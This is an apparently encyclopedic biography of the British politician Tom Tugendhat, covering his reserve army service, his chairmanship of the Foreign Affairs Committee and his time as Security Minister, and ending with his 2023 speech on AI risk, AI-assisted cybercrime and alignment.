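# Tom Tugendhat: from army reservist to UK Security Minister

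## Military and Foreign Office service, and election to Parliament, 2003–2015

Tom Tugendhat (born 27 June 1973) is a British Conservative politician who has represented a Kent seat, now called Tonbridge, in the House of Commons since 7 May 2015. Since 31 August 2026 he has been Shadow Foreign Secretary, the main opposition party's chief spokesman on foreign affairs. Before politics he served in Iraq and Afghanistan as an army reservist and worked in Afghanistan for the Foreign Office.

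A minister is a politician whom the prime minister appoints to help run a government department, with authority over officials and, often, legal powers. A shadow minister is the opposition's counterpart, who questions that minister and sets out what the opposition would do instead, but has no department or such powers. An MP who holds neither post is a backbencher. Tugendhat has been all three, and his war service has remained relevant in each role. According to BBC News' *Tom Tugendhat* (2022), people often gave his criticisms of British foreign policy extra weight because he had served in both wars (his August 2021 speech on Afghanistan is the best-known case). The details of that service therefore matter, and some are less settled than a reader of the short biographies might think.

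### Iraq, 2003

Tugendhat came to the Army fairly late, through his study of languages. He read theology at Bristol, took a master's degree in Islamic studies at Cambridge and learned Arabic in Yemen. He then worked as a journalist in Beirut, where he set up a public relations company. Back in London, he became a management consultant and then an energy analyst (for Bloomberg, according to Edelman Global Advisory's *Tom Tugendhat*). Around the same time, he joined the Territorial Army.

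The Territorial Army, since renamed the Army Reserve, is the part-time branch of the British Army. Its members keep civilian jobs and train in their spare time, but the government can call them up for full-time service on an operation. The Intelligence Corps, with which Tugendhat is usually associated, collects information about an enemy and works out what it means for a commander.

The Army mobilised Tugendhat for the March 2003 invasion of Iraq as an Arabic-speaking intelligence officer and attached him to the Royal Marines, the Royal Navy's infantry. His government biography, *The Rt Hon Tom Tugendhat MBE VR MP*, and a fuller one by his local party, Tonbridge Conservatives, both give this account. *Reserving Judgement*, a House Magazine interview from soon after the 2015 election, also places him in the invasion force with the Intelligence Corps.

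The official record of his commission does not fit this neatly. On 2 September 2003 The London Gazette (2003), which publishes the state's military appointments, announced that Officer Cadet Tugendhat had become a second lieutenant, on probation, on 16 July 2003, after Baghdad had fallen in April. He first joined the Educational and Training Services Branch, which runs the Army's education, and transferred to the Intelligence Corps on 29 July. The announcement gives him both an eight-digit and a six-digit service number, as it does the sergeants and privates whose commissions appear on the same page. This suggests that he held no earlier commission.

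On paper, Tugendhat went into Iraq as an officer cadet. "Intelligence officer" probably describes his job there, not his rank, and an army short of Arabic speakers had an obvious reason to take a fluent cadet. This is a guess, though, as the biographies don't explain the discrepancy, and his exact status during the invasion remains unresolved.

It is also unclear whether Tugendhat's accounts of being wounded describe one incident or two. In 2016 he told Pam Mills, in *MP's time in Iraq informs his views on invasion's failures*, that shrapnel had hit him in the face early in the campaign, that it "wasn't too serious" and that he had not noticed at the time. In 2022, while running for the party leadership, he gave The Sunday Times another account, which Guernsey Press (2022) repeated. He said he was in a very small group that fought a running battle for nine or ten hours, and that a British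 helicopter fired on him by mistake. He also said he was shot through the chin and in the top of the chest, where his body armour stopped the bullet. The National's *Who is Tom Tugendhat?* (2022) added that he "hadn't noticed" being shot. Both versions include a wound to the face that he didn't notice, so they may well describe the same incident, although the first attributes the wound to shrapnel and the second to a bullet.

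Tugendhat told Mills that it was obvious very early on that nobody had a plan for what would follow the invasion of Iraq, and he called the war "strategically unwise". Chilcot's inquiry into the war had just reported, and most of the public anger was directed at Tony Blair. Much of Tugendhat's anger was at senior commanders and diplomats who, in his view, should have seen that the strategy was failing and had stayed silent.

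### Civilian work, 2003–2007

After the invasion, Tugendhat went back to his job in the City. He was then asked to help distribute the new Iraqi dinar, which replaced the banknotes of Saddam Hussein's government. This meant getting very large quantities of cash to where Iraqis could exchange their old notes. For six months he ran distribution in the central region, which included Baghdad and the cities around it.

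The two versions of his party biography differ on how much of the money he distributed. When he was a candidate, Tonbridge Conservatives credited him with distributing "some $4.5 billion-worth of cash". In the later version, $4.5 billion is the total that went into Iraq, and he distributed "much" of it. The later version is more plausible, because he ran one region and not the whole country. Neither version names his employer, but both place the work after his return to civilian life, so counting it as civilian is safest.

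He then spent a year on various projects, including helping Moroccan ports comply with modern protocols. In 2005 the Foreign Office asked him to go to Afghanistan to work on the country's new National Security Council, the office that coordinated strategic advice to President Hamid Karzai. According to Tonbridge Conservatives, he set strategic goals for the office, and he worked in Dari, one of Afghanistan's two main languages. Accounts of his role differ. The party biography describes him as helping to "grow" the council, while the career summary in the government biography states that he went "to establish" it. Forces News' *Who is Tom Tugendhat?* describes him as advising Karzai himself. The party's account is the most modest and the most detailed, and is probably the most reliable.

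One of the council's members then became governor of Helmand, the southern province where British troops would do most of their fighting, and asked for Tugendhat as his adviser. This time he worked in Pashto. The local party says the two of them set up Helmand's first administration not run by a warlord since the Soviet invasion of 1979. That claim comes from his own political side and doesn't address how well the province was governed. By the summer of 2006, British forces were in heavy combat there.

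Both Afghan jobs were civilian, and together they lasted about two years. Edelman Global Advisory wrongly placed them after his army service ended in 2013.

### Helmand in uniform and the staff jobs, 2007–2013

Tugendhat had been back in Britain only briefly when the Royal Marines unit he had served with in Iraq was sent to Helmand and asked him to come too. He agreed to be mobilised and served for two more years, finishing his last patrol in July 2009. In Afghanistan he served with Dan Jarvis, who later became a Labour MP and succeeded him as Security Minister.

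Less is public about his day-to-day work. "What is public is that I was an intelligence corps officer," he told The Sunday Times, in remarks that Forces News reprinted. He said he had served mostly with small units of Royal Marines and alongside other government departments. He also said he had been "almost constantly deployed on operations" between 2003 and 2009, with a year in Iraq and four in Afghanistan. The totals are about right, but the phrase suggests more military service than the record shows. He spent two of the four years in Afghanistan working for the Foreign Office and about half of the year in Iraq working on the dinar. He also worked on Moroccan ports at some point during this period.

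He received the MBE (military division), a junior grade of the Order of the British Empire, in the New Year Honours published on 31 December 2009. It was probably for his service in Afghanistan, although at least one profile ties it to Iraq. The government biography, Tonbridge Conservatives and The House Magazine link it to his two years with the Marines, which ended in July 2009, and Edelman Global Advisory links it to operations in Afghanistan. Some of these biographies probably copy one another, but the timing also supports Afghanistan, since the honour came less than six months after his last patrol.

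Tugendhat's last two army jobs were in London, both for General David Richards. Richards became Chief of the General Staff, the head of the Army, in 2009 and put him on the Army Strategy Team. The team prepared the Army's case for the 2010 Strategic Defence and Security Review, in which the government decided the role of the armed forces and what size it could afford. The reforms that followed cut the Regular Army to 82,000 and set a target of 30,000 for the Reserve. When Richards became Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of all the armed forces, he took Tugendhat with him as military assistant. A military assistant is a senior officer's personal staff officer, who prepares briefings, follows up decisions and gives private advice. The post can carry considerable influence but has no command authority. The government biography calls Tugendhat "the" military assistant and principal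 adviser, while Edelman Global Advisory describes him as one of several assistants.

He left in July 2013, a few days after turning 40. By then he was a lieutenant colonel, according to Tonbridge Conservatives. The biography dates this promotion to his time on the strategy team. He had also helped establish the Armed Forces Muslim Association.

### Soldier, reservist or sailor

According to the Tonbridge Conservatives biography, Tugendhat "left the British Army" and "remains a reserve officer". Both can be true if he ended his full-time service in July 2013 but kept his commission.

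Sources conflict on which reserve he belongs to. The government biography, which covers the period up to his departure from office in July 2024, lists him as still in the Army Reserve, and Forces News called him an Army reservist that summer. Yet he reportedly transferred to the Royal Naval Reserve, the Navy's part-time branch, on 1 April 2022; the source cited for the move is a Gazette entry of 28 June 2022. If he did, the government biography was out of date on this throughout his time as a minister. His reported naval rank, lieutenant commander, is equivalent to an army major, one step below lieutenant colonel. He may have held the higher army rank only temporarily, for the staff job, or he may equally have accepted a lower rank in order to transfer.

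Some short profiles also make his reserve service look like a regular soldier's career. Tugendhat was commissioned at 30, and his known work was in intelligence and on senior officers' staffs. But European Leadership Network's *Tom Tugendhat* says he entered Parliament "following a career in the British Army" and only afterwards calls him a reservist. The Catholic Herald introduced him in 2016 as a former lieutenant colonel who had fought in two wars, and did not mention the reserves. A reader of either would most likely think he joined up in his early twenties and commanded soldiers for two decades.

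A mobilised reservist on patrol in Helmand runs the same risks as the regulars beside him, and soldiering seems to have been Tugendhat's full-time occupation from 2007 to 2013. He has also been open about serving in the Reserve. He defended it at some length in The House Magazine, arguing that it had once existed to fill gaps until the regulars arrived, and now supplied skills that a standing army could hardly afford to keep, such as rare languages and emergency medicine. That description fits his own case fairly exactly. The longer biographies also mention the Territorial Army plainly.

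### The Policy Exchange reports

Within months of leaving, Tugendhat co-wrote the first of two reports on the law of war for Policy Exchange, a centre-right think tank. He wrote *The Fog of Law* (2013) with Laura Croft, and *Clearing the Fog of Law* (2015) with the legal scholars Richard Ekins and Jonathan Morgan. The reports argued that judges had extended peacetime law onto the battlefield, and that commanders who expected to be sued would become too cautious to fight well.

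The argument had two legal strands. One concerned the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), the treaty enforced by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), the court held that the convention covered Iraqi civilians whom British soldiers had killed in Basra, because Britain was exercising public authority there. The reports countered that war already has its own law, chiefly the Geneva Conventions, written with combat in mind. Detention shows the mismatch most clearly. The laws of war allow an army to hold enemy fighters until the fighting ends, but the ECHR's list of permitted grounds for detention does not include this.

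The other strand was negligence. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed families of soldiers killed in Iraq to pursue claims over equipment and training. It also interpreted narrowly the old doctrine of combat immunity, which keeps decisions made in battle out of the courts. Tugendhat and his co-authors wanted Britain to derogate from the ECHR, meaning to suspend parts of it, during future operations abroad. They also wanted ministers to revive the Crown's former immunity from such claims in wartime. Tugendhat later opposed leaving the convention, a much bigger step than derogating, but later still said he was prepared to do so.

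The judges in *Smith* disagreed about how serious the danger was. Lord Mance, dissenting, warned of the "judicialisation of war", an argument close to the reports' own. The majority thought that courts could protect soldiers from careless procurement while staying out of decisions made under fire. The convention allows derogation only in war or an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and Lord Bingham had doubted in 2007 that an overseas mission from which Britain was free to withdraw could ever qualify. Derogation would not have ended the worst cases either, since no state can suspend the ban on torture. Theresa May's government nevertheless announced in October 2016 that it intended to derogate in future conflicts.

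### Selection and election

Tugendhat told The House Magazine that he decided to enter politics only after leaving the Army in the summer of 2013, and that he had "never been terribly party political", though his values had always been Conservative. Sir John Stanley, the Conservative MP for Tonbridge and Malling since 1974, had announced his retirement, and at the start of November 2013 Tugendhat was chosen to replace him as candidate in an open primary, in which voters who are not party members can take part. Tonbridge Conservatives date the selection to 2014, but the BBC reported the primary on 2 November 2013, and Tugendhat's remark in mid-2015 that he had started the fight "a year and a half ago" fits the earlier date.

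Because the seat was safe, being selected as the candidate was harder than winning the election. According to UK Parliament's *Tom Tugendhat Elections won*, he received 31,887 votes (59.4%) at the general election of 7 May 2015, with a majority of 23,734. The runner-up therefore received 8,153 votes.

On entering Parliament, Tugendhat insisted that he was not "a representative of the Armed Forces" and named schools and dementia care as his priorities. He was "slightly cautious" about the target of spending 2% of GDP on defence and preferred to set the budget as a share of government spending. He told The House Magazine that he and the other new Conservative MPs would fight the government "very strongly" where they disagreed with it, but that their aim would be to change its policy, not simply to rebel.

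## Chairing the Foreign Affairs Committee, 2017–2022

MPs elected Tugendhat chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee on 12 July 2017, two years after he entered Parliament. He unseated Crispin Blunt, a fellow Conservative who had held the post since 2015. At 44, Tugendhat was the youngest person to have chaired the committee. MPs elected him again in January 2020, and he remained chair until he became a minister in September 2022.

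### What the committee can and cannot do

The Foreign Affairs Committee is a cross-party group of eleven MPs that examines the spending, administration and policy of the Foreign Office, which became the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office in 2020. Like other select committees, it cannot make policy. After a general election, the parties share out the committee chairs roughly in proportion to their seats, and only MPs from the party allotted a chair can stand for it. The whole House then ranks the candidates in a secret ballot. Each party elects its own MPs to the remaining places.

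The Conservatives kept the Foreign Affairs chair in 2017, so only another Conservative could replace Crispin Blunt, the incumbent. But Theresa May had just lost her majority, and most of the MPs voting came from other parties. Blunt had campaigned to leave the EU, while Tugendhat, like most MPs, had wanted to stay. That probably helped Tugendhat with the opposition parties, although the ballot was secret, so this can't be checked. Blunt had been willing to criticise his own party as chair, and in 2016 his committee blamed David Cameron for the failure of Britain's intervention in Libya.

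The committee chooses its own inquiries, collects written evidence and questions witnesses, usually in public. It can formally summon people and documents, but not MPs or peers, so it cannot force ministers to appear, though they nearly always do. If anyone else refuses, it can report them to the House for contempt, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666. When the City law firm Linklaters declined to give evidence about its Russian business in 2018, the committee could do little more than criticise it in print.

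At the end of an inquiry, the chair proposes a draft report, which the members go through and can amend. By convention the government replies within two months. *Disinformation diplomacy*, which the Foreign Affairs Committee published on 27 March 2026, had a deadline of 27 May. The deadline is not strict. The committee published the replies to all four of the main reports discussed below more than two months after the reports, though it may have received some of them earlier. Ministers can also reject every recommendation, so a chair's influence depends largely on publicity and on getting members of rival parties to agree on the same text.

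### Russian money in London

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia were poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury. Tugendhat called the attack "certainly a warlike act" by Russia, if not an act of war, and the government expelled 23 Russian diplomats. The committee asked whether London was helping to finance the Russian state while Britain was trying to punish it.

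The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Moscow's Gold* (2018) argued that Russia's oligarchs keep their fortunes only as long as Vladimir Putin allows it, and do favours for the Kremlin in return. The journalist Oliver Bullough compared them to medieval aristocrats who held their property at the king's pleasure. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russia, said the favours were often small, such as a donation to a particular website or populist politician abroad. If this argument is right, the Kremlin can call on money that oligarchs hide in London, and laundering it is a threat to national security as well as a crime.

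Much of the evidence for this came from journalists and Putin's opponents, and the committee admitted it could not measure the problem. One witness, Vladimir Ashurkov of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, guessed that 100 billion (he gave no currency) had come to Britain from Russia over twenty years, and thought most of it was legitimate. The committee accepted that dirty money was a small part of London's financial system. RFE/RL's *British Parliament Report Slams Effects Of 'Dirty' Russian Money* (2018) quotes Tugendhat's reply that the possible damage to foreign policy "dwarfs the benefit of Russian transactions in the City". The Kremlin reacted angrily.

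The committee's best example was En+, an energy company controlled by the billionaire Oleg Deripaska, which raised about £1 billion on the London Stock Exchange in November 2017. En+ used the proceeds to repay a loan of almost $1 billion from VTB, a Russian bank under sanctions since 2014. Emile Simpson, a Harvard researcher, told the MPs that the repayment did not breach sanctions, and the committee considered the rules flawed because they allowed it.

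The MPs wanted the government to close such gaps with its G7 partners, impose sanctions on more people close to the Kremlin, and stop sanctioned banks from helping Russia sell its debt. They also asked for faster progress on a public register of the real owners of overseas companies that owned British property, which ministers had promised for 2021. Nine members agreed the text without a vote. One was Priti Patel, whom Tugendhat replaced as Shadow Foreign Secretary eight years later.

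The government adopted several of these ideas, mostly late. In July 2020 it first used its new power, which the committee had welcomed, to sanction human rights abusers. Parliament created the property register only in March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ministers had promised the register before the 2018 report, so the committee deserves credit for pressing them, not for the idea. The committee also wanted Britain's Overseas Territories, such as the British Virgin Islands, to open their company registers to the public by the end of 2020. The territories later promised to do so by the end of 2023, but most missed that date too.

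The committee returned to the subject in June 2022 with *The cost of complacency*. The MPs called it "shameful" that it had taken a war to make the government act, according to Law Gazette. Tugendhat, in comments published by Ekklesia, blamed "successive Governments", which included those of his own party. The government agreed to give the registrar at Companies House, which keeps the national company register, more power to check the register's accuracy, according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Cost of Complacency Government response published* (2022). That reform became law in 2023. But in the debate on the report, recorded in the House of Commons' *War in Ukraine* (2022), committee member Neil Coyle called the government's reply "at best, tepid". His colleague Bob Seely listed the same weaknesses as in 2018, including underfunded investigators and lawyers who faced almost no risk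 of prosecution.

### China: the committee's report

The committee began its China inquiry in November 2017. It wanted to know how China worked with the international rules and institutions that Britain relied on, and how Britain could encourage China to do so constructively (Foreign Affairs Committee, *How should the UK manage its relations with China?*, 2019). Tugendhat presented the committee's report to MPs on 4 April 2019 and said the work had taken more than a year and included a visit to China (statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2019).

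The committee's main finding was that China "intends to subvert" the existing human rights system by promoting an alternative, rather than reform it. Radio Free Asia's *U.K. Lawmakers Say China 'Subverts' Global Rights Norms, Erodes Hong Kong's Freedoms* also reported the MPs' advice that Britain should "recalibrate" its policy, because Xi Jinping had concentrated power in the Communist Party and Chinese foreign policy served the party's aims. This was a clear break with the "golden era" of relations that Cameron's government had announced in 2015. The committee wanted the government to publish its China strategy in a single document, but did not call for Britain to cut ties.

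The government published its reply on 21 June 2019, according to UK Parliament's *China and the international rules-based system inquiry*. No such strategy followed while Tugendhat was chair. Policy hardened over the next two years, but events in Hong Kong and Xinjiang, the pandemic and American pressure all pushed it in that direction, so the committee's influence is hard to isolate.

### China: his own campaign

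By then Tugendhat was also campaigning on China in his own right. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government decided to let the Chinese company Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G mobile networks. Ministers argued that keeping Huawei out of the "core", which handles a network's most sensitive functions, could contain the risk. Tugendhat and other opponents replied that the distinction between the core and the rest of the network would not last as the technology developed, and that a Chinese company could not refuse an order from the Chinese state. On 10 March he was one of 38 Conservatives who rebelled over the issue, cutting the government's majority to 24.

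In July ministers reversed the decision. They banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and told operators to remove what they had by 2027. The official reason was that new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from trusted chip suppliers, so British experts could no longer vouch for its equipment. Ministers were probably influenced both by the sanctions and by the rebels, who had shown that the original policy might not survive another vote.

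In April 2020, Tugendhat and another Conservative MP, Neil O'Brien, founded the China Research Group. Its name recalled the European Research Group, a group of Conservative MPs who had pushed for a harder Brexit. The founders said they wanted better-informed debate about China's rise, and the group published research and held events. It had none of a select committee's powers or cross-party membership, and its publications did not represent Parliament's views. Outsiders could easily miss the difference between the group and the Foreign Affairs Committee because Tugendhat was the public face of both.

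### The Chinese sanctions, 2021–2026

On 22 March 2021 Britain, the EU, the United States and Canada imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, whom China had detained in very large numbers. China retaliated against Britain on 26 March by sanctioning nine people and four organisations, accusing them of spreading lies and disinformation.

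The list included Tugendhat, O'Brien and the China Research Group. The other parliamentarians on it were the Conservative MPs Iain Duncan Smith, Nusrat Ghani and Tim Loughton and the peers David Alton and Helena Kennedy. It also included the barrister Geoffrey Nice, who was chairing an unofficial tribunal on the Uyghurs, and the academic Joanne Smith Finley. China did not name the Foreign Affairs Committee, which suggests that Tugendhat's campaigning had annoyed Beijing at least as much as his reports.

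The sanctions barred the nine and their immediate families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. They also froze any property the nine had in China and prohibited Chinese citizens and institutions from doing business with them. The China Research Group said it was tempting to laugh the sanctions off as a tantrum, but called them sinister. The travel ban meant Tugendhat could no longer lead a committee visit like the one that had informed the 2019 report. In September 2021 the Speakers of both Houses barred the Chinese ambassador from Parliament for as long as the sanctions lasted.

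China's sanctions on Tugendhat lasted nearly five years, including his whole time as Security Minister. On 30 January 2026, during a visit to Beijing, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly announced that China had lifted its restrictions on serving British parliamentarians. This covered Tugendhat, but apparently not those on the list who were not in Parliament. Some of the sanctioned politicians were unenthusiastic because they did not want their freedom to travel to be part of a bargain that did nothing for the Uyghurs.

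### Kabul: the speech and the inquiry

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, and three days later the Commons returned from its summer break to debate it. Tugendhat, who had served in Afghanistan, spoke of veterans' anger, grief and rage. He described an Afghan father carrying a dead child and begging for help, and said this was what defeat looked like. He called it shameful that President Joe Biden, who had never fought for his country's flag, had questioned the courage of Afghan soldiers. He argued that patience had won the Cold War and that Britain should work more closely with European allies so that it did not depend on one partner's decisions. MPs listened in silence and then applauded, which Commons custom discourages.

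Tugendhat had already made his view of the withdrawal very plain when the committee opened its inquiry in September. One of its witnesses was Lord Richards, the former head of the armed forces, for whom Tugendhat had worked as military assistant. The committee's *Missing in action* (2022) quotes Richards on the first page of its introduction, calling the decision to leave "strategically illiterate and morally bankrupt". A reader might reasonably discount that part of the report a little.

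The findings about the Foreign Office are much harder to dismiss, because they rest largely on dates, officials' own answers and the evidence of two whistleblowers from the department. The United States had announced its withdrawal in February 2020, yet ministers and officials kept hoping it would reverse the decision. Britain had a scheme for Afghans it had employed directly, but no plan for those who had supported its work without being on its payroll. On 16 or 17 August 2021, after Kabul had fallen, officials began to consider how to evacuate this second group, and the Foreign Secretary, Dominic Raab, approved a scheme on 19 August. Civilian evacuations ended a week later, and the department's most senior official, Sir Philip Barton, stayed on leave until then.

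Staff of the animal charity Nowzad were called for evacuation at a late stage, although they did not meet the department's criteria. The committee could not establish who had made this decision, because nobody had recorded it. Several senior officials believed that Johnson had intervened. He denied it, but the committee found no other plausible explanation. It called the department's answers "at best intentionally evasive, and often deliberately misleading", and said that Barton should consider his position. Seven MPs from three parties, including three Conservatives, approved the report without a vote.

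The committee also recommended secure records of locally employed staff, clear principles for helping local partners in a crisis and a review of how the department handled officials' concerns. In its reply that July, quoted in North Edinburgh News' *Missing in Action*, the Foreign Office accepted that there were "fundamental lessons to learn" and promised to raise its standards, but denied that ministers or officials had tried to mislead MPs. Barton stayed in his post until January 2025.

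### Two remarks that drew criticism

In February 2018 Tugendhat praised Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, for "rightly showing a vision for Saudi Arabia" and said the country's new place in the global economy would benefit the world. The prince was also directing a war in Yemen that had killed thousands of civilians. The praise looked even worse that October, when Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. Tugendhat had been talking about economic reform, and many Western politicians were saying similar things that winter, but the chair of a committee that reported on human rights might have been expected to mention Yemen.

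After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he suggested that Britain could expel all Russian citizens. Critics pointed out that this would include dissidents and people who had settled in Britain long before. He then said he had meant only "all Russian citizens connected to the Putin regime". The clarification brought him back into line with *Moscow's Gold*, in which his committee had written that most Russians in Britain had no such links.

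### Technology, standards and AI

In the last of these inquiries, which began in early 2021, the committee examined how the Foreign Office should deal with technology companies and with rival states' plans for technology. The inquiry centred on technical standards, the agreed specifications that let equipment and software from different makers work together. Engineers can write a standard to protect users' privacy or to make surveillance easier, and products around the world may then follow it for years.

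The Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that Russia and China were using standards to rewrite international rules in their own favour, and that the government's response was "incoherent and muted". Announcing *Encoding values* (2022), the MPs warned that Britain might become "a rule-taker rather than a rule-maker". They wanted a minister with clear responsibility for the subject, and closer work with countries such as India and Brazil, which had not yet settled on either a democratic or an authoritarian model. They also thought ministers were too reluctant to block foreign takeovers of British technology firms. Tugendhat added that the largest technology companies had more geopolitical influence than many states, so diplomats had to deal with them directly.

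AI was a side issue. The announcement does not mention it by name, but does refer to the algorithms that companies such as Google and Meta use to decide what people see. Alicia Kearns, another Conservative, raised the subject at a hearing on 1 March 2022, recorded in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Tech and the future of UK foreign policy* (2022). She asked whether the Foreign Office used AI in its main work, such as preventing atrocities and protecting Britons abroad. Chris Jones, a senior official, said it had looked at using AI in consular cases and to identify networks of influence, but would not discuss atrocities. He also warned that setting standards too early could push a technology in the wrong direction. Tugendhat's own questions that day were about organisation, such as how to make technology the business of every embassy, not just a single envoy.

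The government accepted more of this report than of the one on Afghanistan. In its reply, which the Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) published on 24 October, the Foreign Office announced a technology centre, more technology envoys and an exchange programme that would place diplomats in technology companies. By then, Tugendhat had been a minister for seven weeks. Kearns, his successor as chair, welcomed the promises but wanted to see them carried out. In March 2022, a minister had told the committee to expect the international technology strategy "shortly", but it came out a year later.

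## Security Minister, 2022–2024: powers, decisions and statements on AI

Liz Truss made Tugendhat Security Minister on 6 September 2022, the day she became prime minister. She had beaten him and others in that summer's leadership contest. Rishi Sunak, who replaced her seven weeks later, kept Tugendhat in the post until the Conservatives lost the general election of July 2024. After five years of recommending policies to ministers who were free to ignore him, Tugendhat could now make some policy himself, though less than his title suggests.

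### What the post could decide

As Security Minister, Tugendhat was a minister of state, the middle of three ministerial ranks, below the secretary of state who heads the Home Office. His brief covered counter-terrorism, cybercrime, fraud, organised crime and state threats (hostile acts by foreign governments short of war, such as spying, sabotage and interference in politics). He attended cabinet and could argue his case there, but he was not a full member.

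Most of the Home Office's legal powers belong to "the Secretary of State". A junior minister can usually exercise them in the Home Secretary's name, but not some of the most intrusive ones. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, for example, a secretary of state must personally decide whether to let MI5 intercept someone's calls, and a judge must then approve the decision. MI5 answers to the Home Secretary, but its director general runs its operations. The police and the National Crime Agency choose whom to investigate. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence, is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that answers to the Foreign Secretary.

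That left Tugendhat to prepare laws and take them through the Commons, set priorities for officials, and bring departments and companies together. He served under three Home Secretaries: Suella Braverman, Grant Shapps (for six days) and James Cleverly.

### State threats

Tugendhat (2023) said in *Security Minister speech at International Security Expo* that his predecessors had rightly concentrated on terrorism, but that in his first year he had put "a huge amount of emphasis" on state threats.

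Sunak asked him to lead the Defending Democracy Taskforce, which began work in November 2022. It brought together ministers, officials, the intelligence agencies and the police to protect elections, politicians and public institutions from foreign interference. The taskforce had no legal powers of its own and relied on each department to carry out its share of any agreed plan, so it is difficult to say what would have gone differently without it. Labour kept the taskforce after 2024.

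The National Security Act 2023 was the main law of Tugendhat's time in office. Priti Patel, then Home Secretary, introduced the bill in May 2022, before he took office, and he later helped steer it through the Commons. The act replaced espionage laws dating from 1911 to 1939. Those laws made it a crime to collect information useful to an "enemy", whereas prosecutors can now rely on a suspect's link to a foreign power. The act also created offences of sabotage, foreign interference and helping a foreign intelligence service in Britain. Tugendhat said the government had asked whether it had the powers it needed, and "the truth is we didn't".

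His clearest contribution was the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which the government added to the bill in October 2022. Anyone directed by a foreign state to influence British politics must declare the arrangement. Ministers can also put a state on a stricter tier, where people must register almost anything they do in Britain at its direction. The scheme did not start until July 2025, under Labour, with Russia and Iran on the stricter tier but not China.

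People expected most of Tugendhat on China, since Beijing had sanctioned him in 2021. In September 2022 Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, reported that Chinese police forces were running unofficial "service stations" abroad, including in Croydon, Hendon and Glasgow. The stations apparently helped Chinese citizens with paperwork, and the group suspected that they also pressured people Beijing wanted back. Tugendhat told MPs in June 2023 that the police had found no evidence of illegal activity at the British sites on behalf of the Chinese state. The Foreign Office had told the Chinese embassy that such stations must not operate, and the embassy had replied that they were permanently closed. He thought police and public attention had already suppressed whatever the stations did. Nobody was prosecuted, and his announcement relied heavily on the embassy's word.

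On 14 March 2023 Tugendhat said he had asked the NCSC to look into TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. It was Oliver Dowden, the Cabinet Office minister, who banned it from government phones two days later because of the data it could collect. The ban did not cover officials' personal phones or affect the public.

The Home Office published a revised version of CONTEST, the government's counter-terrorism strategy, in summer 2023. The new version kept the existing framework but described a domestic threat that was less predictable and harder to detect. In May, the Home Office had published a draft of "Martyn's Law", named after Martyn Hett, one of the 22 people killed in the 2017 Manchester Arena suicide bombing. His mother, Figen Murray, had campaigned for it. The draft required larger venues to have a security plan and train their staff, and asked less of smaller ones. The Conservatives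 left office without passing it, and it became law in April 2025.

### Fraud, and whether the charters worked

The government's Fraud Strategy of May 2023 promised to cut fraud by 10% from its 2019 level by the end of 2024. It announced 400 new specialist investigators, a replacement for the much-criticised reporting service Action Fraud, and a ban on cold calls selling financial products. Tugendhat also relied on charters, voluntary agreements in which companies promised to make fraud harder to commit. Accountants, banks and telecoms companies already had them, and twelve large technology companies signed one in November 2023.

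Critics thought the voluntary charter was too lenient on technology companies. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, argued that most scams started on online platforms, yet banks refunded the victims with no contribution from the platforms. Consumer groups also doubted that the charter would change much.

In *Fraud and AI*, a speech of 31 October 2023, Tugendhat agreed that the vast majority of fraud began online. He said the Online Safety Act would force platforms to act against fraudulent posts and advertisements, and that existing charters had already contributed to a large reduction in scam texts and a 13% fall in reported fraud.

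The 13% figure seems to come from the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which is based on interviews with the public and so includes fraud that victims never report, but it can't show what caused the fall. By the end of 2024 the survey's estimate had risen by about a third in a year, to roughly 4.1 million incidents, and the government had missed its target. Tugendhat had left office halfway through that year. The rise does not prove that the charters failed, but it has to count against them if the earlier one-year fall is treated as evidence that they worked.

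### The CYBERUK speech, April 2023

Tugendhat gave his fullest statement on AI at the NCSC's annual conference in Belfast, five months after ChatGPT was released. The government published the speech on 20 April 2023 as *Security Minister CYBERUK speech*. Most of it was about ordinary cybercrime. Before turning to AI, Tugendhat reported that 11% of businesses had been victims in the past year, at an average cost of about £15,000, and invited comments on plans to let the authorities seize internet domains that criminals were using.

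Tugendhat said chatbots were only recognising and repeating patterns, not yet thinking. But he said artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, was beginning to look possible and would transform the world more than almost any other advance in history. He also said AI was already helping Ukraine spot malicious Russian activity and could help the police find people grooming children online.

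Tugendhat predicted that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and simpler by "automating the hunt for the chinks in our armour". An attacker needs a weakness in the target's systems, and finding one takes time and skill. He had just described how criminals sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to gangs with no technical skills, and AI would lower the barrier to such attacks further.

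He then rejected calls to stop AI development altogether. Four weeks earlier, in an open letter, the non-profit Future of Life Institute had called for much less, a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Tugendhat said he understood the calls to stop, but that the genie would not go back in the bottle and nobody could "write laws against maths". He quoted Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, as saying that technology happens because it is possible. (The wording appears to be Sam Altman's paraphrase of Oppenheimer, from a newspaper interview the OpenAI chief executive gave a few weeks before.) Tugendhat added that Vladimir Putin had said whoever led in AI would rule the world, and that China was a strong rival.

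The first argument is that a halt cannot work because the knowledge has already spread. The second, which doesn't depend on the first, is that democracies would be foolish to stop while Russia and China carried on.

He instead wanted a "national mission" to solve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims and values its makers and users intend. He said it was essential to be confident, by the time AGI arrived, that people could control it safely. He did not say what Britain should do if AGI arrived before alignment was solved. His second argument makes that outcome more likely, because a country racing its rivals has a reason not to wait for a solution.

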